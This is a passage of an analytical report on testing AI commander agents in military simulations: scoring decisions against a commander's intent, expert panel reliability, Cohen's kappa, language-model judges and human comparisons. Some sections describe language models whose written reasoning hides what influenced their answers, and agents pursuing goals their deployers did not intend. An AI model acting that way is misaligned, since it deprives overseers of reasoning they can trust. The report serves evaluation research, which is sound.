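In the first anomaly, enemy artillery destroys the bridge at 15:30, when 180 of the brigade's vehicles are across and 220 are not. A ford four kilometres to the north can take 110 vehicles an hour, so the rest can still cross by 18:00 if the battalion secures the ford by 16:00. The agent can no longer keep the bridge open, but it can still get the brigade to the eastern road in time. It should ask before moving to the ford, because the move means leaving the bridge approaches that the table of conditions requires it to cover. The evaluator makes sure no reply arrives, so after ten minutes the agent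 has to decide alone.

The commander's record reads: "Secure the ford and tell the brigade. It has to get east tonight, and the bridge was only a way across. I would reject anything that leaves vehicles on the near bank overnight." Here are four answers an agent might give:

| Decision | Stated reason | Decision acceptable? | Reason agrees? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secures the ford and tells the brigade | The brigade must reach the eastern road tonight | Yes | Yes | Intent match |
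| Secures the ford and tells the brigade | The ford is the best place from which to destroy an enemy company | Yes | No | Coincidental match |
| Protects the waiting vehicles until engineers can build a new bridge at dawn | The brigade must reach the eastern road tonight | No | Yes | Mismatch, though a lenient commander might accept it |
| Defends the remains of the bridge | The order was to hold the crossing | No | No | Mismatch |

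An evaluator who looked only at outcomes could not tell the first two answers apart. The second agent would have stayed at the bridge if the enemy company had been there instead.

In the second anomaly, the mission ends early because a neighbouring unit opens another bridge. Part of the brigade uses it, and all 400 vehicles are across by 16:30. The battalion still has 38 working combat vehicles. Two reports then arrive, one of a weakened enemy company retreating south and one of another company heading for a junction that the brigade's supply trucks must pass on their way to the eastern road. The commander expects the agent to send ten vehicles to the junction and keep 28, the minimum in the table of conditions, at the bridge, because the river crossing was a means to a larger purpose.

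An agent that chases the retreating company is pursuing enemy losses, which the commander said have no value in themselves. An agent that waits at the bridge until 18:00 is harder to score. Waiting breaks none of the conditions, which do not mention the junction, and is a mismatch only if the commander has recorded that doing nothing would be unacceptable. The same decision would pass with a commander who preferred the battalion to stay put and report.

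### What a stated reason can show

This scoring assumes that an agent's stated reason is connected to its decision. A language model's *chain of thought* is the working it writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls such an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what caused the answer inside the model, and warns that logically correct steps can be a rationalisation after the fact.

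Researchers usually test this by planting a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer in the hint. Its working acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent between models, and a different method of classifying the same cases gave 82.6 per cent overall. When the hint was that a professor favoured the answer, acknowledgement fell to 53.9 per cent. Similarly, a decision-support tool that has picked up which plan the colonel likes might recommend that plan but give only tactical reasons.

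Young also counted keywords and found that the models mentioned the hint about 87.5 per cent of the time in their working but only 28.6 per cent in their final answers. An evaluator who keeps only the final explanation may therefore lose the most informative part.

Hint experiments may make models' stated reasons look less reliable than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes evidence that models reason more faithfully when they need the reasoning to do the task, and they are more likely to need it in a long planning problem than in a quiz. It also cites work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

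*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at identifying the evidence their decisions depended on. However, prompting models towards human-like rationales made their explanations more like human ones but less faithful. It would therefore be a mistake to instruct an AI commander to justify each decision by the commander's intent. Among the officers, referring to the intent statement was associated with success, but a language model instructed to refer to it will probably do so whatever it decides.

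A better check is to change the fact the agent cites as its reason and rerun the test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, a model misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, which is strong evidence that the names had misled the model.

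Suppose that in the second anomaly the agent sends vehicles to the junction in 27 of 30 runs and gives the reason "because the brigade's supplies must reach the eastern road". The evaluator then changes only the brigade's route in the order, so that it turns north after crossing and its supplies no longer have to pass through the junction. If the agent still sends vehicles there in 25 of 30 runs, its stated reason explains very little of the decision. If the number drops to 4, the decision did depend on the purpose. The check also works for a reinforcement learner, which gives no reasons, provided that the evaluator changes something the agent can observe.

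An agent's account of its own behaviour is best treated as a hypothesis for this kind of test to check. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own behaviour. Each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data, so they found no evidence that a model has inside knowledge of what causes its behaviour. Tools for reading a model's internal activity did not improve predictions either.

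### The nearest tests of AI agents

No published study appears to have given an AI commander the officers' test, with a real commander's expected response recorded before the agent decides. A few recent studies measure parts of this test.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Each model read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief, which another language model graded against requirements written by military planners. There were ten crises and 1,257 requirements. Across all models, the briefs met 66 per cent of the requirements about the higher headquarters' mission and intent, but only 38 per cent of those about the decisions the commander would later face. They met 33 per cent of the requirements that called for a judgement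 no document stated. The models were evidently much better at restating an intent than at identifying the decisions it would require, and an anomaly tests the second skill. But the benchmark ends before any plan has failed, and it has no human briefs for comparison.

*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) tested four small language models on ten commands expressing a mission's intent. Some commands involved unexpected events, either unknown vehicles or a disruption from which the mission had to recover. One model succeeded every time. Others did what the user asked but broke policy limits, or sent several units to the east gate and left other gates uncovered. The paper scored success and compliance with policy, but ten commands are too few to rank the models.

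*ALIGN* (2025) steers language models towards a chosen human attribute in medical triage and measures how often their choices fit it. In one case, a model chose to treat a thief first because the thief's injuries were more serious. After the researchers steered it towards "moral desert", it chose to treat the person who had tried to stop the thief first, and cited that person's greater moral merit. Both the decision and the reason changed in the intended direction. However, a general attribute is a much simpler target than one commander's purpose in one operation. *AgentMisalignment* presents nine evaluations, none of them military, of whether agents spontaneously pursue goals that their deployers did not intend.

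### What standard is fair?

No practical test could show that an AI commander always matches its commander's intent. A sponsor may want that standard, but human subordinates come nowhere near it. An agent that matched the intent in 32 out of 32 independent episodes could still have a true failure rate as high as about 9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent at the same confidence would take 299 independent episodes without a failure, and replaying one anomaly 299 times would not count. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) considers complete assurance that an AI system shares its commanders' goals "arguably impossible" and suggests thresholds instead, such as extensive testing without a violation of certain constraints.

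The officers' 34 per cent is not a suitable pass mark either. It was measured in four battalions more than 25 years ago. An agent's mistakes can also spread further than an officer's, because an agent installed in ten headquarters may misread the intent in all ten, while a captain who misreads it misdirects one company.

It is fairer to compare the agent with officers who face the same anomalies under the same commander and scoring. The agent should do at least as well as they do, and its mismatches should be no more harmful than theirs. Limits need a separate, stricter rule, because an agent that shells the town has failed no matter how many other episodes it matched. Testing officers also helps to locate the fault. If both the officers and the agent go wrong on the same anomaly, the most likely cause is the statement of intent, and the commander should rewrite it before anyone retrains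 the agent.

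## Choosing experts and measuring how reliable their judgements are

Some conditions in the table for the river crossing require judgement, such as whether the battalion's vehicles cover both approaches to the bridge. Experts have to make these judgements, and they also help to build the simulation and the tests. Because experts make mistakes and disagree, an evaluator needs to know how far to trust them before using their verdicts on an agent.

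### Four jobs for different people

Experts supply knowledge, such as how quickly a tank company can ford a river, and write the scenarios and anomalies. They help set the standard by saying which decisions would be acceptable, although the commander ultimately decides questions of intent. They also judge what the agent did.

Suppose one retired major does all four jobs. She believes vehicles can use the ford in any weather, and the developers build this into the simulation. She writes the anomaly that destroys the bridge, records the ford as the right answer, and later gives the agent full marks for choosing it. If rain makes the real ford impassable, the test cannot reveal her mistake, because her belief shaped the agent, the scenario and the verdict. A judge who had not done the other three jobs might have asked whether vehicles can use the ford in the rain.

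She also has a stake in the result. Campbell and Bolton (2005), in *Validating Human Behavior Representations*, warn that experts who helped to develop a model should not be the only ones to evaluate it. Few sponsors can find enough qualified people for four separate groups. If there are only enough for two, the judges should be separate from everyone else, because they have the last chance to catch earlier errors.

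Some questions, such as how fast vehicles cross a ford, should be settled by measurement rather than by asking experts. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) advised developers to take their data from research, field observation and small experiments, and to use expert judgement only as a last resort. It found that many developers treated expert judgement as their main source.

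### Face validation and its critics

In *Validating Human Behavioral Models for Combat Simulations*, Simon Goerger describes how face validation usually works. An expert gives the model orders or changes its situation, watches what it does, and decides whether the behaviour is realistic enough for the intended use. Goerger, a US Army officer then at the Naval Postgraduate School, called this the most common way to validate models of human behaviour.

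Relying on expert judgement is common partly because the alternatives are difficult. A commander can respond to even a simple situation in many ways, and there is rarely a record of what real commanders did in the same one. The model may also behave differently each time it runs. If it is a neural network, the kind of program that includes language models, it is hard to examine much beyond its inputs and outputs. Goerger notes that validation is also often left until last and gets whatever time and money remain, which leads sponsors to cut the number of experts and runs.

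Campbell and Bolton don't dismiss face validity, though they report that psychologists consider it the weakest form of validity. Asking experts helps to win over future users, and careful questioning can reveal specific faults for the developers to fix, such as vehicles parked on a slope where no company commander would put them.

Christopher Lawrence, who directs the Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, is much harsher about face validation. He asks whose opinion counts, whether these people are independent of the model's builders, and how closely they look. He suspects that it is often a way to "sprinkle holy water" on a model. The US Army's own pamphlet on validation calls face validation a "point of departure" for more comprehensive work, but Lawrence says that this work very rarely follows. He is relying on his own experience, but he has more than most, having managed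 or created at least six databases for validation. He also says he has never seen a face validation report. This may be his most damaging observation, because without a report an outsider cannot find out which runs the experts watched or what they objected to.

A panel's approval shows, at most, that the runs the experts watched did not look wrong to them. It cannot show how the agent will behave in other situations, or that real commanders would have made the same decisions.

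### What happened when 182 officers judged one simulation

In *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models* (2004), Goerger, Darken and McGinnis tested the experts themselves. They recruited 182 US Army lieutenants and captains who had urban warfare experience from the infantry captains' course at Fort Benning. In groups of 20 to 30, the officers watched simulated soldiers carry out two attacks and one defence in a model of the base's training village. They then answered 159 questions adapted from the forms the Army uses to assess real platoons and squads.

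The researchers varied two things. They told some officers that the display showed a live exercise and others that it showed a simulation. They also gave each officer one of three scales: pass or fail, five points, or seven points. To measure accuracy, they compared the answers with a key of their own. They looked for four patterns that they classed as bias:

| Bias | What the officer did | Officers |
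|---|---|---|
| Performance | Gave no definite answer to at least 20 per cent of the questions | 23 |
| Anchoring | Stuck to an early verdict in over 90 per cent of later answers, despite contrary evidence | 30 |
| Confirmation | Gave an overall verdict that did not follow from his or her own answers about the parts | 55 |
| Contrast | Switched from lenient to harsh, or the reverse, partway through | 5 |

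In all, 97 officers, or 53 per cent, showed at least one of these patterns, but some of them may not have been unreliable. One officer answered only 16 questions because he felt that the simulation showed too little to judge the rest, and his may have been the most careful response of all. An overall verdict can also reasonably differ from the average of its parts if one failure, such as leaving a flank unguarded, matters more than ten successes.

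The choice of rating scale strongly affected the verdict. The researchers converted all ratings to a range from 0 to 1 and counted an average of 0.667 or more as a pass. On the four overall questions, groups limited to pass or fail averaged between 0.78 and 0.94. Groups using five- or seven-point scales averaged between 0.43 and 0.70, and most of their averages fell short of a pass. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because if every officer thinks the behaviour deserves 0.7, a graded scale averages 0.7 but a pass-or-fail scale averages 1. Still, a sponsor who saw only one group's verdict would not know that another scale might have reversed it.

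The best scale depended on how detailed the judgement was. Officers who used a pass/fail scale were more consistent and more accurate when they judged whole tasks, scenarios and overall performance. Those who used a seven-point scale did better at the most detailed level, where they combined judgements of small steps into a judgement of one task.

Removing the 97 officers moved the average accuracy score about halfway to the key, from −0.37 to −0.19. Goerger and colleagues conclude that controlling bias makes experts more accurate and consistent. Some improvement was inevitable, because they had identified several biases by looking for inconsistent or inaccurate answers. Removing the officers also raised almost every group's average and turned six averages into passes. A sponsor who wanted a favourable result could therefore get one by excluding "biased" experts after seeing their ratings.

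Telling officers that they were watching a live exercise did not change the number of bias cases among those who used the seven-point scale, but it did significantly affect how accurate the overall ratings were.

The researchers tested only these remedies, though they also recommended training the experts, describing each level of the scale, giving more weight to the more important parts, and using software that warns experts when their answers conflict. The experiments also do not show how well experienced officers would judge a battalion commander's decisions, because the participants were junior and mostly assessed soldiers and squad leaders. Goerger's dissertation, *Validating computational human behavior models* (2004), reaches the same main conclusion, that the choice of scale can reduce the effects of bias.

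### Running a panel

**Selection.** Goerger found that sponsors often chose experts partly for their availability, and that training or certification was not routine. For the river crossing, the best judge is someone who has recently commanded a battalion at a crossing or planned for one. A retired general may have more prestige but remember vehicles and procedures that the army no longer uses. A job title is also a poor guide to reliability. *The Reliability of Threat Assessment Judgments* (Brigham, 2009) compared experts, human resources staff and novices, and found that many predictions about performance held for the human resources staff but not for the experts.

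Experts with suitable experience still notice different things. Phillips, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Happy Hour*, describe two people rating a request for artillery fire. The one with an aviation background concentrates on aircraft the team should have considered, while the one from fire support concentrates on correct radio terminology. Both concerns are reasonable, so a panel should include people from more than one branch.

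The experts should rate decisions blind, without knowing whether a human or a machine made them. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. Some officers will expect an AI commander to be brilliant and others reckless, and these expectations could bias their ratings.

To blind the panel, the evaluator should remove names and response times, and show decisions by officers and by the agent in the same scenarios, on the same display and in the same order format. Someone may also have to shorten the agent's orders, since language models tend to write longer and tidier prose than tired officers do. Afterwards, the evaluator can ask the experts to guess which decisions came from the machine. If half of them did, an expert who was only guessing would get 27 or more out of 40 right about 2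 per cent of the time, so a score that high means the blinding has probably failed.

**Scales with described levels.** A number such as "4 out of 5" can mean different things to different people. Phillips and colleagues use behaviourally anchored rating scales, in which each number comes with a description of what the person does at that level. The US Marine Corps uses such scales to choose its best squad. For the destroyed bridge, a scale might look like this:

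| Level | What the agent does after losing the bridge |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps to its original task and ignores the waiting vehicles |
| 2 | Reports the waiting vehicles but does nothing to get them across |
| 3 | Tries to get them across, but too late or without telling the brigade |
| 4 | Acts in time and tells the brigade |
| 5 | Acts in time, tells the brigade and prepares for an attack on the new crossing |

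The levels do not mention the ford, so an agent that finds another workable crossing can still earn full marks. In one validation, raters who had practised with such a scale for 60 minutes reached an intraclass correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean that all the differences in scores came from the performances rather than the raters. The sample was only 15, and Phillips and colleagues work for a company that develops these scales. Still, the practice takes only an hour and shows the evaluator which descriptions people misread.

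The evaluator might include six repeated plans and six plans with a definite fault in a set of 50, without telling the experts. The repeats, with the unit names changed and the map rotated, show whether experts agree with themselves. The faulty plans show whether they are reading closely. One could send vehicles over a bridge that no longer exists, and another could read very well but leave 220 vehicles on the wrong bank. Before the ratings arrive, the evaluator has to write down any rule for excluding experts, such as excluding anyone who accepts two of the six faulty plans. The rules should catch experts who reject everything as well as those who accept everything.

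Each expert should submit ratings and reasons before hearing anyone else's. Campbell and Bolton call the alternative a BOGSAT, for "bunch of guys sitting around a table". In a hierarchical organisation, a colonel who speaks first may decide the group's ratings. Discussion is still useful afterwards, because one expert may have noticed something another missed, but the evaluator should keep the ratings from both before and after the discussion.

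**Dissents.** Suppose four experts approve the move to the ford and a fifth objects that the far bank is too soft for tanks. A majority vote would discard this objection, even though someone can check it against the terrain. Campbell and Bolton would count expert opinion as evidence of validity only for the parts of a model that every expert endorsed independently. That may be too strict for a large panel, where someone will object to almost anything. The final record should still include each dissent, the reason for it and what the evaluator did about it.

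### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two experts each judge 50 plans as acceptable or unacceptable. Each accepts 40, and they give the same verdict on 40.

| | Expert B accepts | Expert B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert A accepts** | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| **Expert A rejects** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 40 | 10 | 50 |

Their raw agreement is 40 / 50, or 80 per cent, which sounds good. But if each had accepted 80 per cent of the plans at random, they would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. They would therefore agree on 68 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the experts got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

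κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is low here because the experts agree mostly about good plans. Of the 15 plans that at least one expert rejected, both rejected only five, and a panel meant to catch bad plans needs to agree about which plans are bad.

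Fifty plans also give a very imprecise estimate. An approximate 95 per cent interval for this kappa runs from 0.03 to 0.72. With 200 plans and the same proportions, it would run from about 0.20 to 0.55.

Kappa depends on the mix of verdicts as well as on the experts. If each expert had accepted 25 of the 50 plans and they had still agreed on 40, kappa would be 0.6. If each had accepted 45 and they had agreed on 40, they would have rejected no plan in common, and kappa would be −0.11. Raw agreement is 80 per cent in every case. No pass mark for kappa therefore suits every test, and the evaluator should publish the table of verdicts with the kappa value. The set of plans also needs enough bad ones to show whether the experts can recognise them.

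A judge can have high raw agreement with experts without assessing anything. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the median expert rating for fluency was the top mark for 86 per cent of 1,600 summaries, so a program that always gave the top mark would have matched the experts that often. Two language models matched them on only 13 and 25 per cent of the summaries, although their unrounded scores agreed slightly with the experts' ranking.

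For scales with several levels, weighted kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as less serious than one between 1 and 5. For more than two raters, evaluators can use a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, as *Tiny Moves* (2026) did for two people and a language model. High agreement on these measures doesn't show that the experts are right, because officers who took the same course may make the same mistake.

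### What to do when agreement is low

The hidden repeats help to locate the problem. An expert who reverses three of six verdicts when shown the same plans again cannot agree closely with anyone else. If several experts do this, the levels on the scale are probably too vague. The evaluator should rewrite the levels, hold another practice session and collect new ratings. These ratings should be on new plans, because the experts will remember the arguments about the old ones.

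Experts may instead each be consistent but disagree with one another, and then their written reasons matter. Suppose that the five plans that only Expert A accepted all get the whole brigade across but leave the battalion on the wrong bank. Expert A accepted them because the brigade got through, and Expert B rejected them because the battalion could no longer defend the bridge. They agree about what would happen, but to answer "Is this plan acceptable?" they have to weigh passage and defence together. The evaluator should ask about each separately, then combine the answers according to the commander's priorities.

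Some disagreement will remain because, as the National Research Council notes, doctrine is general enough for behaviour to vary a great deal and still conform to it. One expert might keep the battalion's reserve near the ford and another near the town, and each might accept the other's choice. In that case the evaluator should accept both and fail only plans outside the agreed range. Averaging the ratings would penalise the agent for a choice that neither expert considers wrong.

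This remedy is easy to abuse, since anyone can defend a poor plan as a matter of taste. An expert who claims that doctrine allows the plan should cite the relevant part, and the panel should set the range before it sees the agent's answers. Otherwise the panel may be as generous as the battalion commanders who accepted decisions they had not expected.

### Language models as judges

It takes 299 episodes to show a failure rate below 1 per cent. If five experts each spent ten minutes rating every episode, they would need about 250 hours in total. A language model could rate them all in an afternoon, so evaluators have a strong reason to use one as the judge.

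The most direct military evidence comes from *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine language models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and used other runs of language models to score the answers. To check such judges, the researchers had five models decide whether the decisions in 27 scenarios were lawful, and compared the verdicts with a consensus of human experts. With a checklist written by military lawyers, the models agreed with the experts 88.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 71.1 per cent without it. The checklist also cut the share of lawful decisions that they wrongly judged unlawful from 20.0 to 6.2 per cent.

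Li and colleagues do not report how many unlawful decisions the judges missed, but their percentages are possible only if 13 of the 27 cases were lawful and 14 unlawful. The judges therefore missed about 16 per cent of the violations with the checklist and 37 per cent without it. When the purpose is to enforce a commander's limits, missing a violation is more dangerous than wrongly flagging a lawful decision. The test also covered only legal verdicts. The judges rated tactical quality on a scale whose top mark for resources requires "optimal force allocation", with no description of what that looks like.

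How much freedom a judge has can matter more than which model it is. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested this on 378 actions from a cyber incident exercise, in which a die roll decided whether each action succeeded. It compared three ways of setting the number that the roll had to reach: the rulebook set it, a language model adjusted the rulebook's number, or a language model chose the number itself. The die rolls were kept fixed, so only the ruling could change the outcome. In one case, the player claimed a 60 per cent chance and rolled a 10. The action succeeded under the rulebook but failed when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the number itself.

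When the same model judged the same actions again, it changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes if it was adjusting a rule, and 14 to 16 per cent if it was judging freely. A panel of four different models reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only eight because reversals in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The spread of the panel's ratings did not show which rulings were likely to change. The experiment measured whether judgements were stable but not whether they were correct, and a judge can make the same mistake every time.

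Situation reports are a close civilian parallel, because headquarters staff write them for people who have to act. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, had four language models check whether disaster reports contained 15 kinds of information that professionals include. On a sample of 100 items, each model agreed with Kumar at least 70 per cent of the time, but only one reached a kappa of 0.7. Kumar was the only human judge, so the sample doesn't measure agreement with the profession as a whole. Kumar also had a model rate each report's usefulness, clarity, organisation and credibility. More complete reports tended to get higher ratings in some disasters and lower ratings in others.

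Language models rate more generously than people in some studies and more harshly in others. In *Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (2025), which used peacebuilding reports, two of the three model judges gave markedly higher ratings than the human evaluators, whose agreement with each other reached a kappa of about 0.6 at best. One model rated its own reports above a rival's, but the humans preferred them too, so this need not have been bias towards its own work. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), a human rated 180 outputs more leniently than the model did, especially those the model had rated lowest. Some of the gap on those lowest-rated outputs would appear whenever two imperfect raters are compared on the items that one of them rated lowest. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* used one judge for three tasks, and the judge's correlation with a panel of three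 people ranged from 0.16 to 0.58, so a judge has to be checked on the task it will rate.

Human experts can set a low bar when they disagree with each other. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) had 16 experts rate advice on business decisions, and the average correlation between any two of them was only 0.158. The language model's ratings correlated much more strongly with the experts' average, but an average is easier to match than an individual because personal quirks cancel out. It is fairer to compare the model with a typical expert, whose ratings would, by a standard formula, correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15.

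None of these studies tested whether a language model can tell if a decision serves a particular commander's intent. For now, the safest use is to have the model apply an expert checklist of observable facts, such as whether the agent told the brigade that it was moving. The judging model should come from a different model family than the agent, and it should rate every item twice so that the evaluator can report how often its two ratings differ. Experts should read everything it rejects or rates inconsistently, along with a random sample of what it accepts. If they read 59 randomly sampled accepted decisions and would have rejected none, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that they would reject no more than about 5 per cent of all accepted decisions.

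## Comparing the agent's decisions with those of human commanders

An evaluator can put human commanders in the same situation as the agent and record what they do, instead of asking experts whether the agent's decision looks right. The comparison is useful only if the agent ought to decide as people do. In the earlier example of the town with a bridge, six of ten officers pulled back to the high ground, and only one made the counterattack that served the commander's intent.

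### When an agent should resemble people

Human likeness is the right standard when a simulation is meant to teach its users something about people. Fighter pilots who train against simulated enemies are preparing for human ones, so an enemy that wins with moves no human pilot would try may teach them habits that fail in combat. The same standard applies to forecasts of an adversary. A planner who wants to know how a foreign navy would respond to a blockade learns little from an agent that finds the navy's best move if its admirals would never make it. American officers playing those admirals are a convenient substitute for comparison, but an agent that matches them will also match their misconceptions about the adversary.

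Similarity to human commanders is the wrong standard for an agent that is meant to find better plans. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that an AI called Ataraxos beat a four-time world champion at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, winning 15 games, losing one and drawing four. Ataraxos had learned by playing 163 million games against itself, and making it play more like the champion would weaken it.

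The Marine Corps' Mindgame tournament will mostly measure strength of play. Harper reports that participants will play against the AI in a simulation called Command Professional Edition, and can then ask a language model about their strengths and weaknesses, which it identifies from the game data. No results had appeared by 5 December 2026, a few days after play was due to start. A high win rate for the AI would not show that it fights as a human adversary would. To test that, the organisers could show positions from the recorded games to officers who had not seen the games, and compare the officers' moves with the agent's.

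### Machine-made enemy pilots, rated by instructors

In a Dutch experiment from 2019, researchers tested whether a computer could write the behaviour of enemy pilots for air combat training. They started with four scripts that a professional had written and the air force had used in training. Each script controlled a team of four aircraft. A learning program split the scripts into parts, recombined them, tested the combinations in automated battles and kept the four that won most often.

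Sixteen serving pilots of the Royal Netherlands Air Force and one former pilot then fought both kinds of enemy in a simulator, in teams of four. The researchers did not tell them which enemies came from the learning program. Five other pilots, all qualified weapons instructors, rated recordings of the fights. A trial with two instructors showed that rating all 33 recordings in the planned three hours was impossible, so each instructor rated ten from a set of 16. This gave about 25 ratings of each kind of enemy on each question. The trial instructors also needed to know how experienced the human pilots were to judge how intelligent the enemy was, so the researchers disclosed the pilots' experience.

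The questionnaire had nine statements, each with a five-point scale. Eight described specific enemy behaviour, such as forcing the human pilots to change their plan or flying as a real aircraft could. These eight covered how challenging and realistic the enemy was and how aware it seemed of its surroundings. The ninth was about whether the enemy tested the pilots' tactical skills.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show equivalence

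The researchers wanted to show that the two kinds of enemy were equally useful for training, which an ordinary significance test cannot do. Such a test measures the evidence against the assumption that two groups are the same. If the result is not significant, the groups may be the same, or there may be too few ratings to tell. An evaluator could therefore make it very likely that an agent would be rated "not significantly different" from human commanders by asking only three experts.

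An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption. The evaluator first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter for the intended use. The test assumes that the true difference is at least that large, and finds equivalence only if the data contradict this in both directions. The usual version runs a separate test at the 5 per cent level for each direction. This amounts to checking that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval,

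difference ± 1.645 × standard error,

lies inside the margin. The standard error measures how much the estimated difference would typically vary from one sample of ratings to another.

Suppose experts rate an agent's decisions and officers' decisions on a five-point scale, and the evaluator has set a margin of 0.5 points. Here are four possible results:

| Difference in average rating | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant difference (5% level)? | Equivalent? |
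|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.45 | No | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.21 to 0.61 | No | Not shown |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.12 to 0.28 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.65 to 1.15 | Yes | No |

With a standard error of 0.25, the data are compatible both with no difference and with one large enough to matter, while a standard error of 0.05 is small enough to detect a difference that is too small to matter. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, reducing the standard error from 0.25 to 0.15 increases the number of independent ratings needed for each group from 32 to 89.

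The Dutch ratings were equivalent on six of the nine statements, including those about forcing a change of plan, flying realistically, behaving intelligently and testing the pilots' skills. The ratings differed significantly on two others, with the machine-made enemies more often coming close enough to affect the fight and more often reacting to the zone that the human pilots' weapons could reach. On the remaining statement, about whether the human pilots could fire without being threatened, the ratings were neither equivalent nor significantly different. The researchers took these results as moderate evidence of validity.

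Their margin is the weakest part of the analysis. No accepted standard existed for how much two simulated enemies may differ and still count as equivalent, so they calculated the margin from the spread and number of the ratings, using a formula designed to give the test an 80 per cent chance of finding equivalence where it exists. As a result, the margin widens when ratings are fewer or more scattered, and poor data no longer make equivalence harder to show. A fixed margin of 0.5 would have been much stricter. With 25 ratings of each kind and a standard deviation of one point, the two averages would have had to be almost identical to pass. It would be better for instructors to decide before the rating begins how large a difference would spoil the training.

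The experiment also compared machine-made scripts with professional scripts, not with human pilots. Some similarity was inevitable because the learning program built its scripts from parts of the professional ones. The results are fair evidence that enemies using the machine-made scripts could supplement those using the professional scripts in that kind of training. Testing whether either kind resembles a real enemy pilot would require recordings of human pilots flying as the enemy.

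### National security experts and language models in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models directly with people. They grouped 214 national security experts into 48 teams and had each team advise the US president in an invented crisis, in which a US carrier strike group faced a swarm of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect the lives of US service members, limit damage to the strike group and avoid escalation. In the first move, the teams recommended a response and rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. By the second, the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among the militia, and the teams had to plan for China's reaction. There were 21 possible actions over the two moves.

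The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all long since superseded. One model generated the discussion among a team of six, with backgrounds drawn from the real players, and then the team's choices. Each model played 80 games. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

A match means only that Lamparth and colleagues found no significant difference. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, the frequency of an action that about half of the teams chose could differ by some 17 percentage points without reaching significance. Counting matches also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it was more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically.

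The models did not differ from the experts in a consistent direction. In the first move, every model was more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, which avoids a first strike. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. In the second move, all three models were more likely to favour raising defence production at home, but there was no clear pattern overall. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises the study as finding that language models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, which overstates these results.

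Lamparth and colleagues also ran the games with and without the president's priorities. Adding them made GPT-3.5 fire at Chinese vessels more often, although one of the three priorities was to avoid escalation. GPT-4 became less likely to recommend holding fire. The statement of intent clearly affected both models' choices, but this does not show that the choices matched the intent. For GPT-3.5, protecting American lives may have outweighed avoiding escalation, though the experiment did not test why its choices changed.

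Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to any model's choices. This seems to conflict with the Snow Globe experiment, in which "hawk" and "dove" leaders produced very different numbers of wars. The likely explanation is that the Snow Globe personas specified how a leader should act on war, while these descriptions applied to members of a team, and one model wrote the team's whole discussion. The simulated players rarely disagreed and barely responded to each other's arguments, even when the instructions required them to discuss the options.

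The models also chose more aggressive actions when they wrote longer discussions before deciding. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but made GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts. An evaluator could therefore adjust the discussion length until an agent matched the human data, without bringing its decisions any closer to those of humans in another crisis. The evaluator has to fix such settings before the comparison or confirm the match on a scenario that wasn't used to choose them.

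### What newer models do

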